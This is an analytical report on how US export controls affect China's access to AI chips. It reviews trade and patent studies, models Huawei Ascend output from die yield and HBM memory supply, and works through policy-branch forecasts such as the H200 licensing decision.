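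American chip exports to China fell by 22% on the preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant, and by 36% on another. American exports of chipmaking tools showed no clear change. Other countries' exports of the controlled types of tool to China rose by 66%, with increases of 139% for the EU, where ASML is based, and 65% for Japan. Taiwan's exports, by contrast, fell by 38% for tools and 26% for chips.

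The 66% is probably an upper estimate of how far buyers switched away from American tools. The increase is about 37% in a stricter estimate that allows for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products. Some of the increase may also be stockpiling. It became large only about eight months after a rule, and it was greater after the late 2023 rule (74%) than after the October 2022 rule (28%). By then Japan and the Netherlands were introducing their own controls, so Chinese factories had good reason to buy early. The data end in August 2024, too early to show whether purchases fell afterwards.

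### Research and patents in China

Researchers disagree about whether controls make Chinese companies do more research or less. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a large increase after a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) also found an increase, but the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found a decline. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending.

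| Study | Affected companies | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 products controlled in 2007 | Importers of 18 products that BIS dropped from the draft rule | Research spending +49%, patent applications +41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List companies on China's stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Other companies on the exchanges | Research spending and patent applications rise |
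| Cao and colleagues | Entity List companies in a global patent database | Unlisted companies in the same sector with similar patent records | Patent applications −10%, or −14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List companies, 2015–2022 | Matched unlisted companies | No increase in research spending |

Findings by Cao and colleagues may help explain the disagreement. The whole decline in patenting in their sample came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The others filed no fewer patents, and possibly more. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of companies in the sample. For example, if companies with American partners cut their patenting by 20% and the others raise theirs by 10%, the average falls by 10% when two-thirds of the sample have American partners and doesn't change when one-third do.

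The 2007 rule also cut off supplies more completely than the recent rules on chipmaking tools. The affected companies imported 90% less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55% less overall, so other countries didn't make up for the lost American supply. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods then filed 361% more related patents. They probably filed few such patents before the rule, since the share of suppliers filing any rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

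BIS chose the 18 products to drop based on their military value, how much of them the United States exported and whether other countries sold them. Importers of the products that stayed on the list may therefore have been in more advanced businesses, where research was about to grow anyway. Liu and colleagues adjust for differences in earlier sales growth, research and patenting, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

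Controls may also reduce the flow of knowledge into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, compared with unrestricted ones.

### Do controls slow China's chip industry or speed it up?

Liu and colleagues quote two views of the export controls. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in April 2024 that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that the controls were working. René Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, argued in 2025 that the controls force "other ecosystems to grow up".

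Some argue that export controls slow Chinese chipmaking because, without the best foreign tools and memory, Chinese factories make fewer good chips at a higher cost. Others argue that controls speed it up because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, even if the chips are worse, and Huawei and its suppliers can spend the revenue on improving them. Each argument can hold for a different kind of control. A control on finished chips guarantees Chinese chipmakers their customers, while a control on tools makes it harder to serve those customers.

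People on each side of the debate often cite evidence about a different question. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls are backfiring and cites the $130 billion loss in the Fed report. But that figure measures harm to American suppliers, not progress in China, and it covers events going back to 2010, not just the new controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article which argued that the controls may be accelerating Chinese progress by teaching engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. That argument is about AI models, and China could have excellent models and poor chip factories. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* assesses models separately, judging that the controls haven't prevented competitive Chinese models but have severely limited Chinese cloud companies' ability to build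 AI data centres abroad.

The following measurements would bear on the dispute more directly.

| Measurement | If controls slow the industry | If controls speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced by Chinese factories | Below the level expected without controls | Above that level |
| Usable chips per silicon wafer | Stagnates where factories lack foreign tools | Rises as factories learn from larger orders |
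| Chinese toolmakers' sales and research | Grow no faster for controlled types of tool | Grow faster for controlled types |
| Performance gap with foreign chips | Widens | Narrows faster than before 2022 |

The domestic share of the Chinese market is a popular but poor measure of the effects of export controls. Suppose China makes 20 units of compute a year and imports 80. A control cuts imports to 20, and domestic output rises to 30. The domestic share rises from 20% to 60%, although China now gets half as much compute and its factories may have grown no faster than they would have without the control.

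There is little direct evidence on how the controls affected Chinese toolmakers. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's exports of the controlled types of tool fell by about 47%, a weakly significant result, and suggest that Chinese factories bought the tools instead. The toolmakers may also have produced less. The surge in tools from Europe and Japan is evidence against the idea that the early controls gave this market to Chinese suppliers, since Chinese factories could still buy many foreign machines.

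Comparisons between companies can also miss the effect in dispute. If the controls lead all Chinese chip buyers to favour domestic suppliers, including buyers the rules do not cover, research rises in both the affected group and the comparison group. Difference-in-differences subtracts this shared increase, so the estimated effect may be near zero.

### Two years and ten years

Both sides could be right over different periods. The same imaginary country makes 20 units and imports 80. Without a control, its imports stay constant and its domestic output grows 20% a year. A control now cuts imports to 30. The table shows the country's yearly supply for three possible growth rates of domestic output under the control.

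| Case | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No control, domestic growth of 20% | 109 | 204 |
| Control, growth stays at 20% | 59 | 154 |
| Control, growth rises to 25% | 61 | 216 |
| Control, growth rises to 40% | 69 | 609 |

After two years, the control has cut supply by 37% to 46%, depending on the growth rate. After ten years, it has either cut supply by a quarter or tripled it. It is hard to tell from the first two years which will happen, because supplies of 59 and 61 differ by less than the error in most estimates of Chinese output.

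Most of the studies in this section measure effects within about three years. Liu and colleagues followed companies until 2013, six years after the rule, and found that the increase in research appeared quickly and kept growing. This is the best evidence for the longer-term case, but it concerns patents and research budgets, and a company can file many patents without being able to make an advanced chip in volume. The AI chip controls won't be ten years old until 2032.

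### Why the estimates carry over poorly

The average effect of a control across many products or companies can differ greatly from its effect on one important chip. American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% in the trade study. A forecaster who applied that range to the H20 restriction of April 2025 would have greatly underestimated its effect, because Nvidia's Hopper sales to China stopped completely in the next quarter. Trade categories combine advanced AI chips with ordinary ones that remained legal to sell. Trade data also record where goods are shipped from, which may not be the United States for Nvidia's processors, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

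The market for AI chips in China depends on a few sellers, a few very large buyers and two governments. There is no large group of similar cases to average, and more data on the Entity List wouldn't provide one.

Another difficulty is that rules and other events happen close together. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) is an event study of how often programmers copied public code projects in the weeks around four American policy dates. Two of them, the signing of a law subsidising American chip factories and the October 2022 controls, were 59 days apart. The study compares projects related to language models with other projects, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October controls, and interest in language models would have surged with or without a chip rule.

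The same boom may explain why *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their research spending and patent filings more than a comparison group did. CSIS suggests that the affected companies were the ones best placed to profit from demand for AI chips. If so, the comparison group doesn't reliably show how those companies would have done without the controls.

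The effects of Chinese industrial policy are even harder to separate from those of the controls. China's main chip investment fund put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and $28 billion in a second that began in 2019. The government's Made in China 2025 plan aimed for domestic producers to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025. Many factories that opened in 2023 had been decided on before October 2022 and would have needed tools even without the controls. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates would be biased if Chinese policy raised demand for the controlled products at the same time as the controls, and Beijing has a strong reason to subsidize those products.

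Beijing may have introduced some of the later subsidies in response to the controls, in which case an estimate of the controls' effects should include the effects of those subsidies. A forecaster would then have to predict how much more Beijing will spend after the next rule, and a coefficient estimated from the last rule doesn't provide that prediction.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres has even less precedent, because these studies all concern limits on sales, not rentals. The Fed report found that suppliers dropped even unlisted Chinese customers, which suggests that some cloud companies may turn away Chinese clients below the licensing threshold. But Chinese companies made up only 9% of those suppliers' customers on average, so the suppliers had fairly little to lose, whereas a data centre in Johor may have been built for a single Chinese tenant.

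## Models of China's own chip production

To forecast how many AI chips China's own industry will make next year, analysts model the factories, because they can't get that number from studies of past controls. They estimate how many of each part the factories can supply and work out which part will run out first.

### From wafers to finished chips

A foundry prints processor circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and cuts it into pieces called dies. A packaging company then mounts the dies beside stacks of HBM. Every finished chip needs both parts, so the scarcer one limits output:

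chips = packaging yield × min(good dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Packaging yield is the fraction of assembled chips that work. The number of good dies is the number of wafers times the number of dies per wafer times the fraction of dies without a fatal defect. That fraction falls steeply as dies get larger. If these defects occur at random with density D, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−D × A). Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) describes a factory where 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work. With the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

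Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. In the same factory, about 18% of these dies would work. A wafer has room for about 80, so it would supply roughly 14 working dies. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and a wafer would supply about 50 working ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

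In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million of its dies, even if every one worked. "Millions" a year is plausible, since a 50% yield would give 9.6 million good dies.

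Memory is made in a similar way. The manufacturer cuts memory dies from its own wafers and stacks eight or twelve of them, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a yield of 20% to 30% for the newest HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If layers fail independently, an eight-layer stack has a 25% yield when each layer succeeds 84% of the time and a 70% yield when each succeeds about 96% of the time, so a modest improvement in each layer could almost triple CXMT's output from the same wafers.

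### The Ascend 910C in 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-developed the CNAS method for counting smuggled chips, uses a bottleneck model as part of a forecast of China's compute from all sources. For 2026, he assumes two dies and eight HBM stacks per 910C, a packaging yield of 70%, and about 9.4 million good dies. The table shows the results for two possible levels of memory supply.

| HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
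|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 3.3 million | About 610,000 | About 610,000 |
| 2 million | 3.3 million | 175,000 | 175,000 |

The forecast depends mainly on the memory estimate. Seven million stacks are enough for only 1.75 million dies, so the die estimate could be too high by a factor of five without changing the forecast. Huawei would need nearly 38 million stacks to use all 9.4 million dies. Packaging yield also affects output in every case, but raising it from 70% to 80% adds only a seventh, while the two memory estimates differ by a factor of 3.5.

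### Where the memory comes from

Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. They expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The lower figure is two million divided by eight, with no allowance for packaging losses, so it exceeds the 175,000 in the table. They thought Huawei could have made over five million with unlimited memory, but concluded that it would make fewer than one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM.

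A year later, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 was 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The last column below gives approximate H100 equivalents, with a 910C equal to 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 equal to 0.5.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
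| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of these chips don't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered LPDDR, a cheaper, slower type of memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei seems to have used something similar in a chip designed for processing the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Huawei responded to the shortage by changing the parts it used, whereas a bottleneck model assumes that each chip's parts are fixed.

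The two forecasts of chips with Chinese HBM imply different amounts of memory, although the chip counts are similar, at 240,000 in one and 250,000 to 300,000 in the other. A 950DT uses four stacks instead of eight. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, 240,000 of them would need about 1.2 million stacks, well below the two million that Patel and colleagues expected.

The estimate of the remaining stockpile is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. Chips made up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses, and the remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000. The smuggling figures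 are even less certain, because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. It calls the result speculative.

CXMT has also repeatedly taken longer than reports suggested:

- In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that the company was already mass-producing an older type of HBM, two years early.
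- In October 2025, the Taiwanese report 聯合新聞網's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產* expected full production of the newer HBM3 in 2026.
- By April 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*, CXMT was still ordering only enough materials for samples, and an industry source thought mass production that year unlikely.
- In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

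Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks optimistic for 2026. Removing all of them would lower Huawei's total only to about 1.26 million chips and 760,000 H100-equivalents. A delay in Chinese HBM would matter much more in 2027 and 2028, when the stockpile will be gone. Huawei ships HBM of its own design without naming the manufacturer, and this unknown could work in its favour.

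### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of that total, and at most 6% at the extremes of the intervals. For 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100-equivalents using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

The percentage for 2026 counts every source of memory, while the one for 2028 leaves out stockpiled and smuggled HBM, as well as chips like the 950PR, whose memory may well be Chinese. The difference between them therefore doesn't mean that Huawei's share will fall by three-quarters. When only Chinese HBM is counted in both years, the share roughly doubles, from about 0.5% to 1%.

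Epoch AI divides this gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total advantage | Nearly 200× | About 100× |

Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

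The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also found a large gap between Huawei and Nvidia, even when it made what it considered very aggressive assumptions that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's compute would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The think tank also calculated that American exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A decision to license those exports could therefore affect China's compute more than most of the differences between forecasts of its chip production.

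### Huawei's roadmap and the case for faster growth

Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year and expects each to have about twice the computing performance of the last. In September 2026, it brought forward the release of the first version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

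A faster chip doesn't necessarily give China more total compute. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's 960 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, both twice the figures for the largest version of the 950DT. If Huawei had 28.8 million gigabytes of suitable HBM, it could make 200,000 of the 950DT or 100,000 of the 960, and either would provide about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei could use more processor silicon per gigabyte, but it would then need more dies from SMIC.

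The roadmap also depends on packaging. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the planned fourfold improvement from the 950 to the 970 must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make failures more likely, and each failure wastes more good parts.

There is still a serious case for faster growth. For processors, Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei had three chip factories under construction, whose combined output would exceed SMIC's at the time on comparable lines. For memory, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production could start in 2027. CXMT also has money to expand, having made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its planned factories could double its total memory capacity to more than 600,000 wafers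 a month.

For an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumed that by the end of 2030 China would start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, an eighteenfold increase in HBM wafers in four years. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from 880,000 in 2026. The estimate is rough because it uses a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. Huawei's production would grow 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold a year, while world sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so even in this scenario Huawei would lose share unless growth elsewhere slowed.

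Huawei might also get more useful work from each chip. It connects thousands of them into one system, and Chinese developers have a strong incentive to improve its software. Neither of these gains would show up in a count of H100-equivalents. The evidence so far is mixed, since DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers but had to return to Nvidia.

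### How earlier forecasts fared

| Year | Earlier figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 Ascend 910Bs | 507,000 Ascends (Patel and colleagues) |
| 2025 | Huawei's reported target of 400,000; US Commerce Department's 200,000 | About 800,000 (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM (Patel and colleagues) | 1.5 million, partly with smuggled HBM (Epoch AI) |

The reported 200,000 for 2024 and the target of 400,000 both appear in Blablová and Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI. The later estimates are two to two and a half times as high, probably in large part because of foreign dies. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and according to an earlier SemiAnalysis article, TSMC had made the vast majority of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

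A CSIS estimate that did include these dies came closer. CSIS estimated that Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs and could finish about 750,000, as Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, including chips with newer dies from SMIC.

Nobody outside Huawei has an audited count, so the later figures are estimates, unlike Nvidia's reported revenue. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 also relies partly on SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. The errors still suggest that a forecaster should leave more room above a bottleneck estimate than below it, because an overlooked stockpile or substitute part can raise output quickly.

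### Checking the forecasts against data centres

Large data centres, which house many chips, are visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the roofs of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They used the units' type and size to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. By this method, four buildings could support 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two cross-checks, which gave 304 MW from the electrical substation and 230 MW from the backup generators.

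Three of the buildings were already running, judging by blurred fan blades and other signs of activity in the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power in use at 170 MW, allowing for partly empty racks. Cottier and Bye assume that chips start running four months after they are sold, and infer which chip models filled each building from estimates of Huawei's sales. They estimate about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

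That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, though this compares only one site in each country. The Horinger figure is an imperfect test of the production estimates because Cottier and Bye based their assumed mix of chips on those estimates.

The site still helps to judge the lowest production figure. Cottier and Bye think another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, probably has at least as much compute as Horinger. If both use mainly 910Cs, together they hold over 200,000, more than the US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's total AI chip production in 2025. Some of these chips may have been made in early 2026, and cooling equipment shows how many chips a building could hold, not how many are inside. But if Huawei made only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, almost none would be left for its other customers.

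DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The schedule depends on Huawei's production, so the site's progress will test the forecasts of newer chips.

Other evidence also suggests that supply, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company postponed selling its AI chips abroad. CNews reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026.

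### How enforcement changes the inputs

Each control affects a different input in the model, so a forecaster can estimate its effect by changing that input.

| Control | Input | Gap in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| HBM exports | Imported stacks | Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement in December 2024 and enforcement |
| Checks on foundry customers | Foreign dies | Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC |
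| Tools for making processors | SMIC's wafers and yield | Some SMIC factories could still buy older ASML machines capable of making Ascend dies |
| Tools for making HBM | Chinese stacks and their yield | American etching tools need a licence, but equivalent Japanese ones don't |

With Grunewald's inputs, the seven million HBM stacks that Samsung shipped in about a month would be enough for some 610,000 910Cs, close to the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei made in all of 2025. A model that applied the HBM control from the day of its announcement would have been wrong by almost a year's production.

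As long as memory is the bottleneck, stricter controls on SMIC's tools would hardly change the number of chips Huawei can make. Tool controls still affect the speed of each chip, and the supply of dies could later become the limit if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

Controls on memory tools work slowly because factories keep the machines they already have. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be added to the Entity List. They also note that Japan and the Netherlands often match American tool controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders. Forecasters should therefore apply a new tool control mainly to the growth of CXMT's capacity in later years. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip, so even an immediate loss of wafers would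 take that long to reduce the supply of Ascends.

Action against HBM smuggling would have a quicker but limited effect. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling accounts for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips in 2026, including 150,000 that use stockpiled memory that would have been used up the year before without smuggling. A large failure of enforcement would matter more. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise from about 1% to 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

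## Models that branch on a policy decision

The H200 decision of January 2026 concerned a single ageing chip, but it could have brought China about as much compute in a year as Huawei's entire output. A model of chip production can't predict such a decision, so some forecasters divide their forecast into policy branches, one for each option a government has, and give each branch its own probability and compute forecast.

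### Combining the branches

The branches have to cover every possible decision without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 1. If branch i has probability pᵢ and an average forecast of mᵢ, the overall average is:

mean = p₁ × m₁ + p₂ × m₂ + … + pₙ × mₙ

The same weights give the chance that compute C ends up below any level x:

P(C < x) = p₁ × P(C < x | branch 1) + … + pₙ × P(C < x | branch n)

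On each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks a branch at random according to the branches' probabilities, then draws a value from that branch's forecast.

Suppose Washington is equally likely to refuse or grant an export licence. China would get 150,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents if the licence is refused and 800,000 to 1.2 million if it is granted, with all values in each range equally likely. The average is 600,000, which is outside both ranges. A company that planned for 600,000 would be wrong by at least 200,000 either way.

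The median has a different weakness. It is about 240,000 if the chance of a refusal is 55%, but about 840,000 if the chance is 45%. Few people can estimate a political probability that precisely, so a median published alone may depend on a distinction the forecaster can't make. Readers learn more from the probability of each branch and the forecast for it.

### How often the rules change

A base rate is the frequency of an event in the past, and it gives a starting point for the probabilities. If n changes occurred in the last T months, and they arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in the next t months is:

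P = 1 − e^(−n × t ÷ T)

The United States adopted eight further measures on chips in the 49 months after its first rule of October 2022. That rate implies an average of 0.98 measures every six months (8 × 6 ÷ 49) and a 62% chance of at least one in a given six months.

The count of eight excludes reversals. Including the decision to drop the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the promise of H20 licences and the suspension of the affiliates rule raises the count to eleven and the probability to 74%. Other cases are harder to classify. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, but later that month Nvidia's finance chief said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune. An analyst could count this as a policy change or as an announcement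 with no effect.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the changes came in clusters. Four of the eight complete six-month periods since 7 October 2022 contained a change, whether one counts eight changes or eleven, which gives a base rate of 50% for a six-month period.

These numbers don't distinguish tightening from loosening. Applying the formula separately to the seven tightenings and the four loosenings gives a 58% chance of at least one tightening in six months and a 39% chance of at least one loosening. These probabilities also don't measure how much a change will matter. The Framework covered the whole world but BIS never enforced it, whereas a letter to one company ended H20 sales to China within a quarter.

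A forecaster can then adjust the base rate for known deadlines and pending legislation. Data-centre operators with Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, reports that a bill giving the government broader authority over cloud access has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expect more American controls and think China may retaliate. These are reasons to put the chance of another change by mid-2027 above the base rate, but they are not enough to calculate by how much.

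### The B30A scenarios

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares the compute that American and Chinese companies would acquire in 2026 under nine scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them. It considers the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China, with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price.

The model assumes that American companies' chips will provide 6.89 million B300-equivalents that year and Chinese companies' chips 167,000. American buyers get three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and buyers in partner countries get the rest. With no exports or smuggling to China, American buyers acquire 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times as many as China. The Institute bases its B300-equivalent on TPP, so one B300 counts as 3.8 H100s.

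The other scenarios vary how many chips China gets and whether supply is elastic, meaning that chipmakers can produce extra chips for China without taking any from other customers. If supply is inelastic, each chip sent to China leaves one fewer for everyone else.

| Policy | Chips reaching China | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | None | 31× | 31× |
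| Exports banned, some smuggling | 4% of American chips | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| B30A approved, conservative | 26% of Nvidia's | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| B30A approved, baseline | 45% of Nvidia's | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| All American chips approved | 45% of American chips | 1.6× | China leads by 1.1× |

The Institute's summary compares an advantage of 31 times under a ban with less than 4 times after approval. This exaggerates the effect of approval, because the ban in that comparison also stops all smuggling. If smugglers still get 4% of the chips, approval reduces the advantage from about 12 times to 4, which is a factor of three instead of eight.

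The assumed sales are based on earlier periods. The 26% was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, consistent with Fortune's (2024) statement that China had accounted for as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The 45% is based on 2024, when several chipmaking-tool suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue from Chinese buyers who were stockpiling. The assumption about Chinese production may be the weakest input. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is about twice the model's figure, but its estimate for Nvidia is also higher, so the ratio between the countries would change by less than twofold.

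A forecaster who assigns probabilities to these scenarios should average the amounts of compute, not the ratios. Suppose a ban without smuggling and a conservative approval are equally likely, and supply is elastic. The ratios are 31 and 4, which average 17.5. China would acquire an average of 731,000 B300-equivalents, and dividing 5.17 million by that amount gives a ratio of 7.1. The average of the ratios is higher because it gives so much weight to the branch in which China gets very little.

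Washington then approved exports of the older H200, a decision that wasn't among the nine scenarios. It never agreed to Blackwell exports, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The model can still be adapted to this decision. If China had bought 890,000 H200s, equivalent to about 234,000 B300s, the American advantage would have fallen from 31 times to about 13 times, ignoring smuggling.

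Beijing had recently told companies to stop buying two of Nvidia's weaker chips. The Institute also expected such restrictions to be "short-lived or reduced in scope", because Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace the imports.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald published his forecast early in 2026, after BIS eased its policy on the H200. He gave a 70% chance that legal imports would reach a cap of 890,000 H200s, a 20% chance of some other amount, and a 10% chance of almost none. Under BIS's 50% limit, that cap corresponds to 1.78 million H200s shipped to American customers.

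He expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. This total includes Huawei's production and smuggled chips but not rented chips. About 60% of it would be H200s and about 25% Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries.

Readers can recompute the import part by hand. The table uses 3.8 H200s per B300-equivalent. For the 20% branch, it uses half the cap, which is only illustrative. In every branch, it adds 128,000 B300-equivalents from other sources, which is 40% of his total.

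| Legal H200 imports | Probability | H200s | B300-equivalents | With other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cap | 70% | 890,000 | 234,000 | 362,000 |
| Another amount | 20% | 445,000 | 117,000 | 245,000 |
| Almost none | 10% | 0 | 0 | 128,000 |
| Weighted average | | 712,000 | 187,000 | 315,000 |

The average is close to the published 320,000, and H200s make up 59% of it. The average contribution of H200s would be 164,000 if the 20% branch used zero and 211,000 if it used the full cap. The published total is 42,000 below the result in the branch that Grunewald thought most likely and far above the result if imports failed.

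The interval is harder to reproduce because its upper limit of 600,000 is well above the 362,000 in the highest branch. With imports at the cap, the other sources would have to supply 366,000 to reach that limit, nearly three times their central value. Most of the upper half of the interval must therefore reflect uncertainty about Huawei and smuggling, or a chance that imports would exceed the cap.

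The interval starts at 150,000, so there should be a 5% chance of a total below that. The branch with almost no imports has a 10% probability and a central total of 128,000, so more than half of its outcomes should fall below 150,000. That branch alone should therefore contribute more than 5%, before counting any low totals from the 20% branch. The interval should probably start a little lower, unless the other sources supply more when legal imports fail.

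### What happened to the H200

Washington licensed sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on H200s imported into the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express (2026). Nvidia said the first licences, for small quantities, came in February, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Zafar reports in *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* that in May Nvidia had American approval but was still unsure that it would earn anything from the sales. The first chips did not ship until the summer.

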